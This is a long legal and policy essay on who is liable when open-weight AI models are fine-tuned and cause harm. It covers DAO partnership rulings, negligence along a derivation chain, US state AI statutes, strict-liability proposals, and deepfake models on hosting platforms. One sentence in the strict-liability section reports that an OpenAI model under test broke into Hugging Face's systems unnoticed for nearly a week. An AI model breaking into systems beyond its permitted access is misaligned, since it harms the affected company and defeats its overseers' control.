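The bZx DAO ran software for lending and trading cryptocurrency. In November 2021 one of its developers opened a phishing email on a personal computer, and a thief used the developer's key to take about $55 million from users. Nineteen of them sued for negligence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, 2023). They said the repayment plan the DAO had offered would take thousands of years to complete, and they argued that everyone who held the DAO's tokens was a partner.

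A company had run the software until three months before the theft, when its founders transferred control to the token holders. One founder said on a public call that regulators could then ask for whatever they liked, because "we've given it all to the community". The transfer did not help the founders in court, because the judge found that the complaint plausibly described a partnership. The token holders could vote on how to run a profitable service and whether to pay themselves from its funds. He did not think this stretched partnership law very far, because the founders could have registered the DAO as a company with limited liability but chose not to. He dismissed the claims against two companies because the complaint did not show that they had held tokens or helped to manage the DAO.

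Plaintiffs who win such a case might not collect much money. Kitco's *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* (2023) pointed out that the users had named only a handful of token holders and might be unable to find the rest. Some of the users might also have held tokens, which would have made them partners in the group they were suing.

The bZx DAO later became the Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, accused it of running an illegal trading platform. When it settled with the founders, the CFTC reasoned that anyone who voted with their tokens could be personally liable. The law firm Skadden (2022) notes that the agency based this on state cases about associations organised for profit. The CFTC was more cautious in court, where it sued only the DAO and told the judge that it had not sued any individual member,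 according to National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*.

A U.S. court can act against a group's website without finding any of the group's members, as the Ooki DAO case shows. The CFTC won by default in June 2023 because nobody came to defend the DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer explains that anyone who did so would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, 2023). The CFTC (2023) reported a penalty of $643,542, a permanent trading ban, and an order for the DAO and any company hosting its website to take the site down.

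The third case most closely parallels open-source software. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company called Dolphin replied that Lido was only a set of freely licensed programs that anybody could copy and run. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. According to Samuels, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and he was suing whoever ran that particular copy of the software.

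One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus and another on the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido. The judge let him proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had helped run Lido. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

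A lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business told followers that even posting in a forum could make a member liable under this ruling, DL News reported. That seems exaggerated, given what happened to Robot Ventures. But the judge left open whether the partners were only the founders, the large token holders or everyone who had voted. Goldman writes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that he does not know how a court would distinguish among token holders who all have a vote.

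These rulings are not fully settled. In bZx and Lido, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in Ooki only outside groups that filed briefs contested them. As of September 2025, Bloomberg Government's lawyers knew of no court that had decided the question after a full hearing.

### How far does this apply to volunteers?

A partnership has to be a business for profit. BigScience and the early EleutherAI gave their models away, so a court would probably treat either as a non-profit association, however much control its members had. Under California's Corporations Code, members of such an association are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, but they remain liable for injuries they cause by their own wrongful conduct. An article in National Law Review warns that a state which does not recognise unincorporated associations might treat the Ooki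 DAO as a general partnership by default. That would be harder to justify for a group with no business, but a volunteer might still have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

Shared training for money is closer to the DAO cases. Pluralis Research, for example, hopes that the people who train its models will own them collectively. In the bZx case, the judge looked for a right to help manage the business, a share in its profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or services. People who lent machines to Pluralis's 2026 run contributed something, but the company made the decisions. If they also received votes and a share of the income, they would look much like bZx's token holders. Giving contributors more rights therefore makes it easier to argue that they are partners and personally liable. The organisers could avoid this by registering a company or cooperative before they hand out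 the rights.

Registration would help A too. If A became a non-profit corporation, the customer would normally have to sue the corporation and collect from its assets and insurance, not from the members' savings. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed laws limiting liability for DAOs, so a group that meets only online has more than one form to choose from. Bloomberg Government's lawyers add that a group with no capacity to be sued probably can't sue anyone either, which matters if it hopes to enforce a licence like BLOOM's. Registration would give the customer a defendant, but that may be a corporation with no money.

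Incorporation also doesn't protect people from claims over their own carelessness. If one of A's members ran the safety tests and skipped half of them, she could be sued for that whether or not A is a corporation. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 does shield unpaid volunteers for a non-profit organisation from liability for ordinary negligence if they were acting within their responsibilities. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and it leaves the organisation liable. Anyone who receives more than $500 a year in place of pay loses the protection, so it would be little use to people who train models for valuable tokens.

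The Act does not expressly require the non-profit to be incorporated, but an informal collective might have to prove that it was organised for public benefit and run mainly for a purpose such as education. A recognised charity qualifies automatically. The Act does not protect B, because B was not volunteering for any organisation.

### Does the original developer answer for a derivative?

Even if the customer can sue A, she still has to prove negligence, beginning with a duty of care.

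The bZx judge restated California's general rule that people have a duty to avoid causing others harm. Financial loss alone usually doesn't create that duty, so he had to work through six factors before finding that the DAO owed one to its users. The customer would have an easier time establishing a duty because her injury is physical, so she would start from the general rule.

A and B would answer that they only supplied information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts, and that the ideas in a book are not a product. The law professor Jane Bambauer, writing about AI speech in 2023, stressed that courts have been reluctant to impose duties on people who give information to the public. But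 A and B each shaped how their model answers, unlike a publisher that prints somebody else's writing. The *Winter* court also left room to treat software as a product.

Courts treat foreseeability much as Thompson does. A defendant must be able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact accident. This weakens A's excuse, because A expected strangers to fine-tune the model and fine-tuning can remove warnings. B could foresee the loss of warnings even more easily, having trained on answers without caveats.

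A's better argument is that B and C intervened. A later person's act can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the earlier person should have expected it. Two decisions by New York's highest court, both about machines whose owners had tampered with the safety equipment, are close analogies to fine-tuning. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), somebody had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old worker lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer that is not liable for the design of an altered machine may still have a duty to warn people about the danger of altering it.

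By analogy, A might not be liable for what the model became after B retrained it, but might have had to warn B that retraining could weaken its safety behaviour. The case for a warning is arguably stronger for models, because weakened safety behaviour is harder to see than a missing guard on a grinder. The customer would still have to persuade a court that B or C would have read a warning on the model card and acted on it.

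C's failure to test would not necessarily excuse B either. Someone who creates a danger usually can't escape liability by pointing out that a later person should have discovered it.

Product liability is a separate basis for suing, and in many states it does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, which leaves out A and B. C sells the assistant, so the main question is whether bad advice from software can be a product defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially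 helped build its models into the app. The parties later settled, so no jury decided either point.

The maker of a component is normally liable only if the component was itself defective or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. A did not help C build the assistant, and A's own model usually gave the warning. On those facts, a company in A's position would have a good defence, but one in B's position would not, because B's version was arguably defective before C used it.

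| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to the customer | Uncertain | Uncertain, but likelier than A's | Clear, since it sold her the assistant |
| Could it foresee this kind of harm? | Broadly | Yes | Yes |
| Could a later act break the chain? | Perhaps, except for a failure to warn | Less likely | No |
| Strict liability for a defective product | No, unless it is in business | No | Probably, if bad advice can be a defect |

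Scholars disagree about how much to expect of developers in A's position. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that ordinary negligence law gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst harms, and that courts should hold them strictly liable for some of the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objecting to a California bill the same year, wrote that no developer can predict every use of a model and that holding original developers responsible for other people's versions would hurt open-source work. Her argument is persuasive about unusual uses but less so about missing warnings, because A could have told people to repeat the safety tests without predicting the drain cleaner.

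Hugging Face would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It is unclear whether a file of model weights counts as content under that law.

### Three statutes and their thresholds

SB 1047, the bill Li objected to, dealt with derivatives more directly than any American law since. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable disasters, including certain harms costing at least $500 million.

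Open-source developers complained that they would be responsible forever for strangers' versions of their models. Amendments during the summer narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, so that it covered only copies under their control. The amendments also moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and at a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes.

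SB 1047 took almost the opposite approach to the EU's. The Commission's one-third test leaves nobody responsible for a small fine-tune of an ordinary model, whereas the bill would have kept the original developer responsible, at least for preventing disasters. If five strangers had fine-tuned a covered model in turn, its developer would have had to take reasonable care to account for all five versions. This would have covered the changes that the EU's rule leaves out, but it would have put the heaviest duty on the party least able to control the later versions.

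The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the open-source complaint.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires openness instead of reasonable care. The law took effect in January 2026, and its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. The developer must have used that much computation itself, so someone who fine-tunes another company's giant model does not become a "frontier developer" by doing so. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks,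 and only they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives injured people no new right to sue.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by their spending on training and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

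The volunteer and shared-training projects discussed so far are all far below these thresholds. The last column of the table below estimates what the same amount of computation would cost at the rent assumed earlier for B, about $11,000 for 10²² operations, rather than what the projects actually paid.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | Cost at that rent |
|---|---|---|---|
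| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | 0.03% | $34,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% | $67,000 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.4% | $440,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% | $540,000 |
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% | $2.8 million |

At the same rental price, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $112 million, so SB 1047's two tests for a new model were nearly the same. They will diverge as chips get cheaper. Whether a law measures cost or revenue matters more to volunteers. SB 1047 valued computation at market prices, so it would have counted the use of a donated supercomputer. Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, a group with little revenue is not a large developer, however large a model it trains.

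None of these laws would have covered A, B or C. Their models are too small, and an injury to one customer does not meet any of the three definitions of a catastrophe.

Congress has discussed overriding state AI laws but does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

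### The push for strict liability in 2026

In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model under test had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that the company had not noticed for nearly a week. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, took this as an argument for strict liability for advanced AI. American courts already impose strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro might hold the company that hosts a model and the person using it jointly liable. One attraction of strict liability is that judges and juries would not have to work out what careful AI development looks like.

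By October, strict liability was gaining a lot of traction, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), which compared it to the rule that a tiger's owner pays for whatever the tiger does. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argued that it would move the risk from society to the companies hoping for vast revenues.

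Senator Josh Hawley answered AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption by proposing to make them liable for what their bots do. Marcus (2026) agreed with him in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, but objected to using liability as a reason not to regulate. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. It would also treat a company that substantially modifies a system as its developer, which is roughly C's position. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

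The dynamite rule would do little for the customer. Courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities that pose a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Household chatbots are common, and one question about mixing chemicals might have prevented her injury. Porcaro admits that the rule also fits his own examples poorly, because stolen data and lost money are not physical harm.

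Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it might push AI companies into their customers' markets, and it could curtail open-source development. The second makes sense if a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather build the finished products itself. The third worries volunteers most, since careful testing would not protect them from liability and they have no sales revenue to cover damages. Other people also get most of the benefit of a free model, so a collective that had to pay for all the harm would have a strong reason not to publish a model, even one that did more good than harm.

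Supporters have a fairly good reply, at least for volunteers. The proposals concern advanced models, and the projects in the table are far less advanced. Lawmakers could also keep existing product law's rule that only those in business are strictly liable. Companies that give away powerful models would still be covered, but the objection is weaker for them because they can buy insurance and usually expect to profit from the release indirectly. If a company would not publish a model once it had to pay for the harm, publishing it may not have been a good idea, though the company might simply have been unable to charge for the benefits.

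An exemption for volunteers would give companies a reason to hand a risky model to a "community" and keep the profits elsewhere. The bZx founders tried something similar with their trading software. The judge paid more attention to who made the decisions and who could share the money than to what the founders called the arrangement.

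## What can be done after a model is released?

Suppose the customer complains, and C traces the missing warning to B's fine-tuning. C can protect its own customers with a filter, but B's version is still on Hugging Face, and other people already have copies of it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it for every user. But people who download a model's weights have their own copy, which works without an internet connection. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute point out that users can run and modify such a model without the developer's oversight, and that safety filters are often ineffective because users can run the model without them.

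Licences give developers little control over a model after its release. Apache 2.0 grants its permissions irrevocably, so a developer who regrets a release can't withdraw permission from people who keep to the terms. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nobody checks whether they do.

Even removing a model from the site where most people get it may achieve little. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other users uploaded a copy to the same site. A few months later, Hawkins and colleagues found that the model had more than 3 million downloads a month there. Programs probably made many of those downloads automatically, but they could still get the model.

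### What still helps

A developer can still reduce the number of people who use a faulty model, though each measure misses somebody.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the model's page | People who read the page | Programs that download the file; people who already have it |
| Corrected version | New users, and programs that fetch the latest version | Saved copies and derivatives |
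| Removal from the main host | People who would have downloaded it there | Existing copies and re-uploads |
| Gated access | New users, who must identify themselves | Earlier users and users of re-uploads |
| Notice to known users | People who left an address | Everyone else |

A corrected version can spread without anyone having to read a warning. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets the newest version, so if B uploads better weights, some products will start using them automatically. But careful companies often set their programs to keep using one particular version, because they don't want a stranger's changes to reach their customers untested. C would also still have to repeat its merge with the new weights.

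With gated access, people must log in and request the file, and Hugging Face gives the developer their usernames and email addresses. If B had set up a gate from the start, B could have written to C about the fault. A gate set up after the accident would not identify people who had already downloaded the model.

Gates also put off some honest users and don't stop determined ones. Meta put one on its Llama 3 model. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes people on the model's discussion pages who had declined to give Meta their contact details and wondered whether that was why it had refused them access. Other users directed them to copies without a gate. Anyone who followed that advice would not be on Meta's list if the company later sent out a safety notice.

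### How quickly people lose interest in a model

All of these measures depend on someone still looking after the model. Choksi and colleagues collected the records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024, along with the public comments and proposed changes on their pages. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

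To track interest over time, the researchers took the models with at least 100 days of activity and aligned them by the week of their first comment. The numbers of comments and contributors peaked early, fell steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. The researchers also calculated Kendall's τ for each model with at least ten contributors. This score is 1 if activity only rises and −1 if it only falls. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, so activity declined most reliably on the models that had attracted the most people.

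Most of these people had stayed on Hugging Face and moved on to newer models. The number of comments across the site was 769% higher in the last three months of the study than in the first three. Users of MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips, gathered around each new release and then left for the next. Choksi and colleagues compare this to a free-software project whose community leaves to start a rival version every 50 days.

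There were exceptions, such as BLOOM, which was among the models with the most sustained discussion, and Geneformer, a genetics research model whose maintainer replied to people who asked about its data and code. The study also counts comments on only one site, while EleutherAI's members, for example, mostly talk on Discord. Nor does it measure use or maintenance. A developer may still read the page of a model that nobody discusses, and people can go on using a model for years, as they have with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

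Still, a faulty model may remain in use long after the people who understood it have stopped paying attention. The Cyber Resilience Act normally requires five years of security fixes, which is about 42 times as long as the average period of activity on a model's page. That duty suits a company with customers and staff, but a collective like A might have nobody left to carry it out, as was largely the case with BigScience when BLOOM came out. Duties that A can meet before release, such as publishing its safety tests, are more realistic.

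### How a flaw report could reach derivatives

In ordinary software, someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and allows time, often 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. The flaw gets a public ID number, so companies can check whether their products contain it.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2025. They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might concern. They proposed the central body because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

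The private stage is meant to let the maintainer fix a fault before attackers hear of it, but a fix can't reach most copies of an open-weight model. If a prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the prompt helps anyone with an old copy, indefinitely. It would be safer to announce only that the safeguard fails. But if a model omits a warning about drain cleaners, publishing that at once would help everyone who uses the model, and hardly anybody could exploit it.

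The report then has to reach the derivatives, and nobody has a full list of them. Hugging Face could send it to every model that names the faulty one as its parent, then to the models that name those, and so on. Suppose half of all uploaders fill in the parent field. The notice would reach half of the first generation, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third:

share reached in generation n = pⁿ, where p is the share of uploaders who name the parent

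One missing entry hides every model further down that branch. The platform could find some of them by comparing weights, though this is harder for merged models.

With a public register of faulty files, companies could look for faults themselves by checking the register against their own lists of components. C could then find the fault in B's version even if B had never heard of C. The register and notices on model pages complement each other, since a company that keeps no records might still see a notice.

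A derivative may not have inherited the fault, or may have it in a worse form, so a useful report would include a test for it. For B's model, the test could be 20 questions about household chemicals with a description of a safe answer, and C could run it in a few minutes.

### Hosting platforms and deepfake models

If B has stopped reading messages, Hugging Face may be the only party that can act on B's page. It controls the site and has an address and employees. There are also few such platforms. *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a 2025 study of how people make sexual videos of others without their consent, counts tens of model developers and tens of distribution platforms, but thousands of people who modify models and millions of users. It traces a disproportionate share of AI-made sexual video to a few models, whose variants people get mostly from a few platforms such as Civitai, which specialises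 in image models.

Hawkins and colleagues measured how many "deepfake variants", models adapted to produce images of an identifiable person, the public could download. On Civitai they counted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were LoRA adapters, small add-on files made by lightweight fine-tuning. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, a good home computer could produce results in 15 minutes.

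In a second sample, drawn from both Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of 2,083 deepfake variants depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions but generated no images, so they can't say how many variants people used for sexual pictures. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but uploaders had a reason not to advertise a use that the site forbids. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

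A fairly small group did most of the uploading. Of 2,804 accounts, about half had shared only one model, and the rest had shared more than 23 each on average. One account had uploaded 975 models. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning prolific uploaders as well as deleting their models.

The two platforms had different rules, as the study and later reporting show.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
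|---|---|---|
| Rule in early 2025 | No content showing people without their explicit consent | No sexual or suggestive images of real people, but no clear ban on models of them |
| Deepfake variants in the second sample | 197 of 5,158 models (3.8%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18.5%) |
| Removals | Apparently mostly after complaints | Mostly after complaints; active blocking of models for child abuse images |
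| Later change | Received thousands of models that Civitai had banned | Banned models of real people in May 2025 |

Civitai's early rule still let an uploader offer a model for making sexual images of an actress, as long as the sample pictures on the model's page showed her fully dressed. Hugging Face's rule did not have this loophole, but the company seems to have waited for complaints before enforcing it. Hugging Face's lower share of deepfake variants may be due less to its rule than to image-model makers preferring Civitai.

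Civitai did better on child abuse images. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making them, and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues searched model names and descriptions on the site and found none for realistic pictures of children. Their search would miss disguised models, but the result suggests that a platform can keep out openly labelled ones.

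### When the platform also runs the model

Hugging Face also lets people use models in a web browser, on pages called Spaces. The developer of a Space writes the program, and Hugging Face usually supplies the computers. The company has much more control over a Space than over a downloaded file, because when it shuts down a Space, the people who were using it have no copy of the model.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on the site. Seven undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture in response to one plain request. The researchers also set up their own Spaces to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise somebody. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

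Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days later. Her letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites a review of nearly 500 Spaces in which 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked requests. She asked the company how many Spaces it had removed and why it reportedly believed that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible.

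In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. Testing each Space occasionally is much easier than scanning every picture it produces, so the prototype doesn't quite refute Hugging Face. But occasional testing would have caught the seven Spaces, and Hugging Face could have tested the most popular Spaces without building a system for the whole platform.

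### The EU and UK bans

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the July amendment to the AI Act, which forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to make such material, and also general systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards.

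The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and members of the public can complain to them or go to court. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

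It is unclear how far the ban applies to downloadable models. It covers AI systems, and a file of weights is not a system until someone adds a program to run it. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not protect banned systems, but in the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) doubts that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as it covers supplying a finished system. The commercial-activity condition could also exempt a hobbyist who gives an adapter away, at least from the rule on placing systems on the market.

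The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) reported criticism that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. That seems too pessimistic about Hugging Face's Spaces, which are working systems. But on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps, and did not list Hugging Face or Civitai, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and could still clarify how the ban applies to model weights.

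In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The definition included electronic files, so a fine-tuned model or an adapter could count even if nobody had built an app around it. A general image model probably would not, because nobody made it for that purpose. The bill is now law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but it is less clear whether this offence has taken effect, since ministers often bring parts of an Act into force later.

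The UK has separate new offences for tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. Such laws are still needed, as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-made child abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### The case against making hosts the enforcers

A platform that faces heavy fines for leaving a bad model up, and none for removing a harmless one, has a reason to delete anything doubtful. Something like this seems to have happened with pornography. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms responded to new British restrictions by removing large amounts of content and tightening their reviews, and that performers feared for consensual work. Those platforms host videos rather than models, so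 this is only an analogy. But Hugging Face could also delete legitimate material by mistake, such as models that safety researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

Automatic checks would make many such mistakes because harmful models are a small minority. Suppose 3,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models broke the rules, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 2,700 harmful models and about 30,000 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flagged models would deserve removal. Employees would have to review every flagged model. The platform could reduce the work by checking popular models first, since a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads, but that would leave out a model like B's.

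Some checks may also be illegal. Creating a child abuse image is a crime even to test a safeguard, which is why the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised organisations do this testing. A platform without that permission has to rely on labels, complaints and indirect evidence.

When a site removes models, their users can also move them elsewhere. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save the models, and that July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face responded by inviting people to report any that broke its rules. Its executives had written elsewhere that, for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole". *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026)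 describes a 4chan community that makes such images with open-source tools and now targets ordinary people too. It shows that this activity doesn't depend on the large platforms, but it doesn't show that the platforms' removals caused it.

Migration weakens the case for removal but doesn't refute it. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Other copies may have gone to places that nobody searched, but casual users are less likely to find a model on an obscure site. Hugging Face is also a large company whose rules already forbade these models, so it could have removed them too. They might then have moved to a site that ignores complaints.

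None of this enforcement would have helped C's customer, because B's version broke neither platform's rules and was not illegal. Hugging Face could offer her more modest help by putting C's test results on B's page and forwarding a message to the email address behind B's account, without deciding who was at fault or telling anyone who B is.

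## How should responsibility be divided along the chain?

European law would make C pay for nearly all the harm, because C sold the product while A and B gave their models away. That suits the customer as long as C has the money, but it gives A and B little legal reason to be careful. Some proposals for a different division concern who must prevent harm, and others concern who pays for it. These need not be the same party, since a law could require A to publish its safety tests and still make C pay for all the harm.

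### Regulating the original developer, the modifier or neither

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three policies for the EU and the UK. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, make the original developers guard against what modifiers might do, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law.

If modifiers have duties of their own, an official who learns of a dangerous change can deal directly with whoever made it. This also closes a loophole, since a company barred from training on certain data could otherwise set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. But modifiers are numerous and range from individuals to multinationals. The cost of complying would be hardest on the smallest, and some would ignore the rules because they didn't expect to be caught.

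Williams and colleagues would therefore cover only a few modifiers. A modifier would have duties only if the law already regulated the original model and they either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had some other reason to think the change might create an unacceptable risk. That reason could be a warning from the original developer, a big improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or a large amount of computation. Modifiers who met these conditions would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

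Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this test depends on what happened to the safeguards. A 2023 study that Williams and colleagues cite adds to the doubts about judging changes by computation. Most of the cheap improvements in that study helped a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The drawback of their test is that modifiers have to judge the risk of their own changes. B deliberately chose answers without caveats, but perhaps only because they were shorter, so B might honestly deny knowingly weakening any safeguards. Bad advice about a drain also probably isn't an "unacceptable" risk.

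Original developers are easier to regulate because there are fewer of them, and the largest have money and staff. They can test likely modifications before release and leave a safety margin for the rest. Many of the other measures that Williams and colleagues list require continuing control over access to the model. These include monitoring and limiting customers' fine-tuning, checking customers' identities and cutting off those who break the rules. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can do all this, but A cannot. A developer that has to answer for other people's changes may also decide not to publish the weights.

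Guidance is cheap, and governments can use it to try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Official guidance may also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. If a government advised modifiers to repeat the original developer's safety tests, the customer could more easily show that B and C had been careless. However, a hobbyist may never hear of the guidance, and an injured person often cannot find out what a developer did or failed to do.

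Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, when governments regulate original developers, requiring those developers to take likely modifications into account. They would add duties for modifiers only if modified models went on causing enough harm. They have so far found confirmed cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. That is a weakness in a policy of waiting for evidence. The evidence might never appear unless governments investigate whether a modified model was involved when something goes wrong, as Williams and colleagues ask them to.

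### A list of safeguards for each role

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, sets out 15 safeguards for four roles: model providers, model adapters, hosts and application developers. The best argument for dividing safeguards this way is that several people get a chance to catch the same problem. To prevent fake sexual images, for example, a provider can screen the training data, a host can remove models made to produce them, and an application developer can detect such images and take complaints.

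Providers such as A have the largest role in the list, as a main actor in 12 of the 15 safeguards. Adapters such as B are a main actor in only one, fitting safety measures to a particular use, and support seven others. One of those seven is safety testing, where providers are the main testers and adapters and application developers only support them. This would not have worked in the customer's case, because A could not test versions it had never heard of. In a derivation chain, the last person to change the model should be the main tester.

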